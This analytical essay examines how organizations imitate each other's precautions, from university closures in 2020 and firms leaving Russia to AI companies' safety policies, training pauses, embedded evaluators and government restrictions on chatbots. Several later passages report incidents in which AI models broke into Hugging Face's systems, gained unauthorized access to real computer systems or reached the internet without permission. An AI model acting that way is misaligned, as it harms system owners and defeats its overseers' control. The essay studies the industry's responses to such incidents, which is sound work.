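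Managers who know what a precaution costs and achieves can decide for themselves whether to adopt it. When they don't know whether it works, or even what would count as success, they are more likely to copy another organization, because doing so takes little effort and is easy to defend to a board.

### What organizations copy, and why

*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild and Miner, 1997) examined how firms chose investment banks to advise them on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. A firm might choose a bank that many others had used (frequency imitation), one that large or successful firms had used (trait imitation), or one whose clients had done well (outcome imitation). Each type of imitation occurred independently of the others, but outcome imitation occurred only when the outcomes were very striking.

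Uncertainty increased frequency imitation but had mixed effects on the other two kinds. A Stanford University summary gives a simpler account, in which firms facing a hard-to-value target company learned less from other firms' results and paid more attention to how many had used a bank. The study concerned the choice of a bank, but if organizations in danger behave similarly, they will copy common practice when there is little evidence that it works. Research reviewed in *Follow the leader (or not)* suggests that organizations are also more likely to copy large, high-status and high-performing firms, so it may matter a good deal which firms act first.

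*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) divides theories of imitation by motive. In information-based theories, firms follow others that seem to know more, which is informational influence. In rivalry-based theories, they copy competitors to avoid falling behind, which is a form of payoff interdependence.

Copying for information and copying out of rivalry can both lead firms to act in the same week, so the motive can't be identified from the dates alone. A firm that copies for information should follow well-informed organizations even if they aren't competitors, and should stop once it has good evidence of its own. A firm that copies out of rivalry should follow its direct competitors even when they know no more than it does. Rivalry can also discourage a firm from taking precautions that its competitors aren't taking.

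### Universities and leagues in March 2020

Colleges in Seattle, which had an early outbreak of COVID-19, were the first in the United States to move classes online, according to *4 Colleges, 2 Weeks, One Choice* (2022). Closures then spread from the west coast to the east, and many followed a case on campus, as Times Higher Education's *Coronavirus* reported. College presidents could easily track the spread in a public spreadsheet kept by Alexander, a specialist in education and technology at Georgetown University.

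Cevasco, North and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 observations and accompanying dataset of non-pharmaceutical interventions across U.S. universities*, recorded the decisions of 575 universities with more than 5,000 students. All of them announced a move online between 4 and 20 March, and 73% did so from 11 to 13 March. Cevasco and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of isomorphism, the process by which organizations come to resemble each other.

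Universities may equally have acted alike because they had the same instructions. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and federal planning guidance suggested that institutions start such measures when it did. The White House declared a national emergency on 13 March. No university in the sample held out as Sweden's government did, so there is no exception to compare with the rest. *Tracking Campus Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), which covers more than 1,400 colleges, found some suggestive evidence that they followed their peers and responded to pressure from state governments. Colleges that had a hospital or offered a medical degree, and so presumably had more expertise, responded much like the others.

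Sports leagues stopped even faster. On 10 March the Ivy League, a group of eight private universities, cancelled its basketball tournaments. The next day a congressman asked the government's leading infectious-disease official whether the National Basketball Association (NBA) was underreacting or the Ivy League was overreacting. Most NBA owners still leaned towards playing without fans, according to the Associated Press's *NBA suspends season until further notice over coronavirus* (2020). That evening a player tested positive and the NBA suspended its season. By the end of 12 March, the main American hockey, soccer and baseball leagues had also stopped or postponed play, according to Newsday's *Timeline*.

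In *National Hockey League Pauses 2019-20 Season* (2020), the NHL attributed its decision to an NBA player's positive test. Hockey and basketball teams share arenas and locker rooms, so the league thought someone in hockey would probably test positive too. Until then, it had been trying to avoid "premature or unnecessary measures". On this account, the NHL would have stopped even if the NBA had kept playing. But a league would be unlikely to announce that it had stopped because another league had.

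The cancellation of college basketball's national tournament is a more likely case of imitation. On 11 March its organizers said the tournament would go ahead in nearly empty arenas. They cancelled it the next day, after the major conferences had called off their own tournaments. By then an NBA player had also tested positive, which may have influenced the decision.

The Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), which promotes mixed martial arts, held out longest. It staged fights in Brazil without spectators on 14 March, when nearly every other major sport had stopped. It postponed its next three events but kept planning one for 18 April. On 9 April its broadcaster, ESPN, and ESPN's owner, Disney, asked it to stop, and it did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UFC 249 canceled after ESPN, Disney halt promotion’s plans* (2020). In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, the UFC yielded to coercive pressure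 after a month of not following other leagues' example.

### Reopening that autumn

Universities had months to decide how to teach in autumn 2020, and their decisions provide much better evidence of imitation. Acton, Cook and Luedtke (2022), in *The influence of peer institutions on colleges’ decisions*, followed 1,247 four-year colleges day by day. Of these, 36% opened mainly in person, 37% mainly online and 27% with a mixture of the two.

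Only 10.5% of colleges had announced a plan by 1 June, and 49.5% had by 1 July. The study used lists of the institutions that each college compares itself with, about 21 on average, to test whether a college's decision followed theirs. It adjusted for each college's fixed characteristics and for anything that affected a whole state on a given day.

| Change | Effect on the chance of announcing an in-person plan | Effect on the chance of announcing an online plan |
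|---|---|---|
| About two more peers announce in-person plans | +2.5 points | None detected |
| About two more peers announce online plans | −2.2 points | +4.0 points |
| One more COVID-19 death per 10,000 residents of the county | None detected | +1.0 point |

By the end of the summer, the colleges' counties had recorded an average of almost four deaths per 10,000 people. That many deaths had about the same estimated effect on a college's chance of going online as two more of its peers going online. This comparison understates the pandemic's effect because the adjustment removes any response to statewide or national deaths.

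Acton and colleagues checked for shared causes in several ways. When they replaced each college's peers with 25 random colleges, the effect averaged about zero. They also looked at deaths in the peers' counties, which were typically hundreds of miles away. Those deaths should affect a college's plans mainly through its peers' decisions. The flood insurance studies used distant floods in the same way. This method gave a similar but less precise estimate for in-person plans and an unreliable one for online plans. It can't rule out that colleges coordinated directly.

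Rivalry probably explains little of the effect. Nearly 90% of the colleges announced their plans after 1 June, when most students had already paid a deposit, so few colleges were still competing for that year's students. More likely, colleges treated each other's plans as information and wanted a decision that was easy to defend.

If 0.40 is the endogenous effect *b* from the Mill Street model, then for every 100 colleges that health officials persuaded to teach online, about 67 more would follow. Colleges also copied peers that made the riskier choice to reopen in person. Klein, Generous and colleagues (2022), in *Higher education responses to COVID-19 in the United States*, found fewer cases and deaths that autumn in counties whose colleges stayed mainly online.

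### Leaving Russia

Companies that left Russia in 2022 faced the risk of sanctions, boycotts and expropriation, as well as a moral question. On 8 March, a team at Yale published a list of firms that had curtailed their Russian business and firms that had remained. Until then, a firm that did nothing might have escaped notice. The list made staying as visible as leaving. Before a hurricane, people can rarely see which neighbors are staying as easily as they can see which are leaving.

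*Corporate Response to the War in Ukraine*, a study of large American and European companies, found that those quickest to announce their departure from Russia had little revenue there. Balyuk and Fedyk (2023), in *Divesting under Pressure*, similarly found that American firms with a larger share of their operations in Russia were more likely to stay. The early departures were therefore weak evidence that leaving made sense for a firm with factories there.

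Kanchanasakdichai, Liaukonytė and Žaldokas (2026) studied 220 firms with shops, restaurants or other outlets in the United States in *Geopolitical Pressure, Consumer Demand, and Corporate Responses*. After the Yale list came out, public posts linking the war to firms listed as remaining in Russia increased. Spending at those firms' outlets seemed to fall by about 12%, but only ten firms were in this group. The fall disappeared when the researchers gave all places equal weight, rather than more weight to those with higher sales, and supermarket data showed no boycott. Public attention was a more consistent predictor of whether a firm later left Russia than its sales or share price. This looks more like firms responding to pressure than copying each other.

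Davis and colleagues tested imitation more directly in a randomized survey of 2,100 Japanese managers in May 2022. Managers who read that firms from several countries had withdrawn from Russia were more supportive of Japanese firms withdrawing. Reading that Chinese firms were still doing business there reduced support enough to offset this increase. Davis and colleagues chose Chinese firms as competitors that Japanese managers were unlikely to see as a moral example, so the second result suggests that rivalry influenced the managers' answers. Random assignment avoids the reflection problem, but the survey asked for opinions about Japanese firms in general, not what managers would do with their own.

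### Announcing without acting

Sociologists call it "decoupling" when an organization adopts a practice on paper but its real work goes on unchanged. Meyer and Rowan (1977) introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations*, where they argued that organizations adopt the departments, rules and plans others expect of them because this brings legitimacy, then keep them separate from the daily work they would disrupt. Copying makes decoupling more likely because an organization can see a competitor's published policy, such as an AI company's safety policy, much more easily than it can see whether anyone follows it.

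People disagree about how many firms actually left Russia. Most of those that announced an exit did so within six months of the invasion, according to FREE Policy Briefs (2024). *Ukraine war*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, argued that very few Western firms had followed through. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2023) replied to such doubts that more than 1,000 companies had retreated, though it accepted that many had not yet completed their promised exits.

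The share of firms that left depends on what counts as leaving. Of the 220 firms that Kanchanasakdichai and colleagues studied, only 43 (20%) left completely, but in their main analysis 144 of 204 made at least a partial exit. Firms described on the Yale list as curtailing their business later exited at about five times the rate of similar firms not on the list, so early announcements weren't generally empty.

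Some evidence suggests decoupling after the announcements. Firms whose share price did one percentage point better in the weeks around their announcement had an exit rate about 16% lower afterwards. They may have been checking whether an announcement was enough to satisfy people. But some firms that wanted to leave couldn't do so quickly, because Russia required government approval for many sales and later a steep discount, so an unfinished exit isn't always a sign of decoupling.

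### Being wrong in company

Organizations can also copy each other's inaction. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed why a manager who cares about reputation might ignore private evidence and do what other managers do.

Suppose half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers all see the same evidence, which points to the right decision three times out of four, while unskilled managers in effect toss a coin. Two managers each decide whether to close because of a possible danger, and shareholders later learn who was right. If the shareholders assume both acted on their own judgment, they should estimate the chance that the first manager is skilled as follows.

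| The first manager was | Both made the same choice | They made different choices |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 50% |
| Wrong | 50% | 17% |

A manager who wrongly stays open along with everyone else looks no worse than before, while one who wrongly closes alone looks incompetent. Even a manager who is alone in being right gets no credit, because a skilled colleague would have seen the same evidence. Shareholders should be less impressed by conformity once they realize that managers copy each other, but in this example agreeing with the others is the safer choice either way.

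The same reasoning can end the inaction suddenly, because once most organizations have acted, those that haven't risk being wrong alone. The hockey league's worry about "premature" measures fits this account, but it could also reflect an ordinary wish not to cancel a season for nothing. None of the studies of universities, leagues or Russia measured managers' fear of blame, so its importance in these cases is a guess.

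### How firms differ from households

A family can decide to leave within minutes, but a league has to consult its owners and a company its board. Committee members can pool what they know, but they can also mislead one another by keeping quiet. In 2005 the management researchers James Westphal and Michael Bednar found that outside directors of American companies tended to underestimate how many fellow directors shared their doubts about the firm's strategy. This made them less likely to speak up when the firm was doing badly. This is the same pluralistic ignorance seen in the smoke-filled room experiment, although directors have months rather than minutes to correct it.

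Managers also answer to shareholders, who can object to a precaution or to the lack of one. Astvansh, Eshghi and colleagues (2025) found that shareholders reacted better to announcements of leaving Russia that emphasized products and markets. Emphasizing employees and the community, or announcing late, weakened this advantage. Families deciding whether to evacuate don't have shareholders to answer to, and their neighbours usually have to infer their plans from signs such as a packed car. A firm's announcement is clearer and reaches every competitor at once, but it costs much less than leaving.

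Following common practice does not always protect an organization from legal liability. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the American east coast sailed into a storm, and the barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tugs did at the time, so the owners could say that they had followed the custom of their trade. Four years later, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held them liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The ruling gave other tug owners a reason to buy radios without waiting for their competitors.

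## What AI companies and governments have copied from each other

AI companies publish many of their precautions, so a rival can copy them almost word for word. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a "responsible scaling policy". It listed levels of dangerous ability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and promised stricter safeguards at each level and a pause in training if the safeguards weren't ready in time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

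### Safety policies and their escape clauses

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies share thresholds for when a model is capable enough to do severe harm, measures to prevent theft of the model, safeguards against misuse, and conditions for calling off a release.

This resemblance is better evidence of copying than the dates are. Companies that saw the same danger might well act within months of each other, but they would be unlikely to arrive at the same structure independently. They may have copied an adviser as well as each other, though. METR, then called ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on its policy and urged the rest of the industry to adopt similar ones. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative pressure, because the idea came from specialists. The British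 government also asked OpenAI and other leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

Governments had even more influence on the next wave of policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a policy with such thresholds before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in the first half of that February, and Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft. The deadline explains the timing, but the companies had promised roughly what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, so the early policies probably did shape the later ones. Writing a policy also takes little effort, which makes it easy for a company to adopt one without changing what it does (decoupling).

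The companies' escape clauses are also similar. In October 2024, Anthropic added a clause saying it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, on condition that it announced the change and judged that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Either company could have copied the other, but payoff interdependence gives both the same reason for such a clause, because a safeguard that slows one company down protects the public less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without it.

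In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause training even if its rivals did not. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Firstpost reported. In the threshold model's terms, Anthropic had raised its threshold from zero. Yet within six months it had paused some training.

### Two pauses in one summer

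In early June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By mid-July the heads of both companies and of Google DeepMind had each published similar proposals for regulation, all within five weeks (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), but none of this slowed anyone's training.

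Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an AI warning sign, meaning an incident, test result or measurement suggesting that AI systems are becoming dangerous. Other AI companies could all read about it at the same time. The table lists the slowdowns that OpenAI and Anthropic have described since, and one that Anthropic had kept private in the spring. Several concern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

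| When | Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | Froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month | Faulty tasks were getting past its checks |
| Summer, announced 18 August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face incident, and a worrying test result for a model called Astra |
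| Summer, announced 31 August | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Incidents involving its own models |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | An incident on 20 September |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed its next model's main training by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it |

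Anthropic announced a pause in some of its AI training 13 days after OpenAI announced its own pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented Anthropic's pause as the same step that OpenAI had taken.

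The order of the pauses is much less clear. By 31 August, Anthropic's pause had already lasted several weeks and most of the training had resumed, so it probably began before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic could still have known what OpenAI was doing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by 30 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause its own training. The order of events is similarly hard to establish from surveys taken long after a hurricane.

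Anthropic acknowledges one influence in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to investigate its own tests in July. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and its pauses followed. A company has little reason to credit a rival falsely, so this is fairly good evidence that one company's behaviour changed another's. But OpenAI had reported a failure, and Anthropic seems to have treated the report as information about a danger that its own models might share, much as people buy flood insurance after a distant friend's house floods.

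Both companies also had other reasons to pause. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and some people in the industry credited it with both pauses. The letter can't explain why OpenAI first stopped some of its work, because the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates that to immediately after the incident. It might explain why the slowdown lasted, or why both companies publicized their pauses.

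OpenAI was also following its own rules. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability needs extra safeguards during development. On 7 August, the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and it slowed the model's development as the framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, it described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Similarly, some governments had their own pandemic plans to follow in March 2020.

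Unlike the essays and endorsements, these pauses delayed the companies' own work. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in the spring, and froze its training tasks for a month. It didn't disclose the freeze until 31 August, so until then the freeze can't have been a social cue for outsiders who hadn't heard about it privately.

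### An essay and its endorsements

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

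At least Altman had already been moving toward this position, so the speed of these endorsements may make the essay look more influential than it was. Three days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had described OpenAI's own calls for a slower race. The day before the essay appeared, news broke that Altman had told employees the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs (Slashdot, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). OpenAI could have influenced Amodei as easily as he influenced OpenAI, or both companies could have been responding to the summer's incidents.

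Endorsing the essay also commits leaders to little. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that he also said pacing doesn't mean stopping. There seem to be no reports that Google DeepMind or Musk's company paused training after their leaders endorsed the essay. Amodei's critics saw a similar gap between words and actions at Anthropic. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's concern hadn't led him to delay the company's stock market listing.

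Amodei had asked every leading AI company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Another incident soon provided a rough test of whether they would. On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models gained unauthorized access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October the company announced it had resumed reinforcement learning with tighter security and no internet access. OpenAI was responding to its own incident, so its pause doesn't show that it was following Amodei. No other company publicly matched the pause at the time, though rivals may have checked their own systems without announcing it, as Anthropic had in the spring.

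### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's decision of 30 November is the best candidate for a voluntary first move, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model until at least January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It will also try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model in research on making later models more capable.

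Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, wrote that they had echoed Amodei's concerns. They are unlikely to have worked out the proposal in an afternoon, though they may have hurried to publish it. It was also only a proposal, and as of 5 December no rival seems to have announced a matching delay, but five days is too short a time for that to mean much.

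People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about a sixteenth of its 42-day length. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so it can make up most of the lost time.

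The waiting period could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, Lifland's model implies a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research, and about four weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. These figures are projections, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Even so, a rival that copied only the six-week delay would visibly sacrifice some of its commercial position but give the world just a few more days.

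Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which might reassure a rival that fears how its investors would react to a similar delay. But the company had been listed for only 11 days and its shares were volatile, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

AI companies also delay models for reasons that have nothing to do with caution. In 2025 Meta reportedly postponed its largest Llama model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly postponed a model because it had trouble training it on Huawei's chips. In the summer of 2026 the US government twice intervened to restrict or delay access to leading models, according to Axios. Rivals may learn nothing about danger from a missed release date, just as residents may learn nothing about a hazard from a neighbour who is packing her car for a wedding. Anyone counting delays as evidence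 of a spreading norm would have to exclude these cases.

### Outsiders inside the companies

In his September essay Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. The commitment didn't depend on rivals doing the same, though Amodei asked governments to require it of them. On 29 September leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the Accord advocated similar steps across the industry.

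Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had received such access. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it called embedded assessors.

OpenAI acted about a month after Anthropic and had signed the Accord in between. But it had already brought in outsiders after the Hugging Face incident. METR was reviewing that incident in August, before Anthropic announced plans for METR to review an incident of its own. The research group Redwood Research had also examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and Altman had publicly backed independent auditors. OpenAI therefore didn't need Anthropic's example to see the value of outside scrutiny.

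OpenAI most likely took the form of the arrangement from Anthropic. Before September, outside groups usually tested a finished model or investigated a particular incident. Two months after Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside companies, OpenAI was using nearly the same term for something quite similar. The two arrangements differ in detail. Anthropic can't veto its evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

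Letting evaluators in is riskier for a company than endorsing an essay, because they may publish something embarrassing. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR can't. A company could also choose evaluators it expects to be lenient, although METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reporting quite sharply.

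Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the Accord to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. If all six do so in the same fortnight, the most likely reason will be the deadline, as it was with the safety policies published before the Paris summit. The commitments are formally voluntary, but few companies would want to be the one that disappointed the White House, so this looks more like coercive pressure than imitation.

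### Governments against two chatbots

On two occasions, governments have restricted the same chatbot in quick succession. DeepSeek's chatbot became hugely popular in late January 2025, and its privacy policy said it stored users' data in China. A year later, users were getting Grok, made by Musk's xAI, to produce sexualized images of real people without their consent.

| Chatbot | Date | Government | Restriction |
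|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | Italy | Data regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data |
| DeepSeek | 3 February 2025 | Taiwan | Banned from government agencies |
| DeepSeek | 4 February 2025 | Australia | Banned from federal government devices |
| DeepSeek | 15 February 2025 | South Korea | New downloads suspended until late April |
| DeepSeek | July 2025 | Czech Republic | Banned from public administration |
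| Grok | 10 January 2026 | Indonesia | Blocked until 1 February |
| Grok | 11 January 2026 | Malaysia | Blocked until 23 January |
| Grok | Mid-January 2026 | Philippines | Blocked for about a week |

The first four restrictions on DeepSeek came within 17 days, but they look more like separate responses to the same app than governments copying one another. Italy and South Korea acted under data protection law, while Taiwan and Australia were protecting government systems. Each also repeated something it had done before. Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and Taiwan and Australia had already banned the Chinese-owned app TikTok from government devices. The Czech ban is a better candidate for imitation because it came months after the initial alarm, though the country's own cybersecurity agency had issued a warning first. Most governments never restricted DeepSeek, so following the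 descriptive norm would have meant leaving it alone.

The blocks on Grok are a stronger hint of copying, since three neighbouring countries in South-East Asia acted within about a week. Malaysia blocked it a day after Indonesia, but had sent formal notices to Musk's companies earlier that month, so Indonesia's decision may have affected when Malaysia acted more than whether it did. Britain and the European Union opened investigations instead of blocking Grok.

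The three countries also lifted their blocks on Grok within two weeks of each other, though governments in the pandemic had not followed their neighbours in reopening. Each government restored access after the company promised changes, which is a simpler explanation than imitation. Governments also risk much less blame for unblocking a chatbot than for reopening schools in an epidemic.

These episodes are a limited guide to what governments would do if AI systems seemed to be escaping human control. Regulators already had laws on privacy and obscene images, and blocking one foreign app does a country little harm. Restricting a domestic company that is competing with foreign rivals would be much harder.

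### Laws and proposals

American states provide clearer evidence of copying. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York followed in December, and Governor Kathy Hochul said the state's law built on California's. New York had revised its bill to bring it closer to California's, which a shared danger does not explain, although it could explain why both states legislated that year. Payoff interdependence may have contributed to the revision, because a common set of rules is easier for companies to follow and harder for them to criticize as a patchwork.

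Both laws came before the incidents of summer 2026. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued on 3 September, the lead lawmakers behind three such state laws called the incidents a warning shot. Their statement shows that legislators who were already worried noticed the incidents. A state adopting its first such law after the others had would be better evidence of diffusion.

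On 30 November 2026, the same day as the essays from Anthropic and OpenAI, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Most of these ideas were already in the companies' proposals, but governments and researchers had discussed them for years, so it is hard to say who took them from whom.

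Burnham's announcement does not yet restrict any company. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. Britain therefore seems to want at least one other government to act before it binds its own AI industry. If most other governments do too, they could all support the compact and still wait for someone else to legislate.

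## The argument that visible action would set off responses to AI warning signs

If governments are each waiting for another to legislate on AI, one that acted first might get the rest moving, as the older pupils in Kamaishi did when the school next door saw them run. The same might be true of AI companies after a warning sign. The argument for expecting this has five premises:

1. Companies and governments hold back partly because they are unsure what their peers believe and will do, and not only because they disagree about the danger or profit from continuing.
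2. Peers can see an institution's action, and it costs enough for them to believe it.
3. Seeing it makes acting more attractive to them.
4. Enough of them have low thresholds for the chain to continue.
5. What they copy reduces the danger.

### Uncertainty about rivals

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). A company that writes this already takes the danger seriously and is naming its rivals as the obstacle. A 2023 open letter had asked every lab to pause for six months. Felstead similarly explains that none did because none could be confident that the others would follow.

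Companies also have ordinary reasons to continue. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Learning that a rival is worried doesn't cancel those agreements. And unlike people sitting silently in a room filling with smoke, the companies must know a fair amount about each other's views. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. Days later, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

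A narrower version of the premise is more plausible. The companies know roughly what their rivals say they believe, but not what those rivals will do once they start to lose customers because of a pause. This uncertainty still matters, because one reason the companies spend so much on speed is that they expect their rivals to do the same.

### Seeing a pause and believing it

Neighbours can't easily hide that they are evacuating, but AI companies train models in private, and Anthropic disclosed its spring freeze only months later. Even an announced slowdown can have several explanations. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed some cynical readings of the summer's pauses: the labs might be trying to shut out newcomers, rein in their spending, or cope with a shortage of computing power. A pause is good evidence of worry only if a company that wasn't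 worried would have too much to lose by pausing, and a lab with no spare chips gives up very little.

Embedded evaluators could tell outsiders what is happening inside a company, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would stay independent. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and argues that evaluators paid much less would eventually apply for one, while evaluators paid about the same would depend on money from the company's own funders. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. This worry is serious when evaluators have to judge whether a model is safe, but less so when they only have to report whether a large training run has stopped, because that leaves less room for a generous interpretation.

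### When a rival's pause is a reason to continue

Suppose a family's neighbour owns the generator and the chainsaw. The table gives invented scores for how well the family does.

| | Neighbour stays | Neighbour leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Family stays | 3 | 1 |
| Family leaves | 2 | 2 |

The family is better off staying while she is there and leaving once she has gone. Economists call choices like these strategic complements, because one person's action makes the same action more worthwhile for another.

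An AI company may face the opposite situation.

| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company continues | 1 | 4 |
| Company pauses | 0 | 2 |

A company does better by continuing whatever its rival does, and its advantage from continuing grows from 1 to 2 when the rival pauses, because it can then take the rival's customers. The pauses are therefore strategic substitutes, meaning that a visible pause by one company gives the other more reason to continue. Both companies would prefer a joint pause (2 each) to a race (1 each), so this is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. It is the most important difference between an AI company and a household on a flooding street.

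The table leaves out that the rival's pause may also be evidence of danger. If the pause convinced the company that its own models were risky enough to cut the score for continuing from 4 to 1.5, the company would pause too. But a rival can share evidence of danger without pausing, as OpenAI did when it disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

Whether the second table describes real companies depends on how dangerous racing is to the companies themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

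Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on *h*, a measure of how hazardous racing is.

| Hazard of racing | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| *h* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| *h* between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety research |
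| *h* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Keeping pace, but not racing whatever happens |

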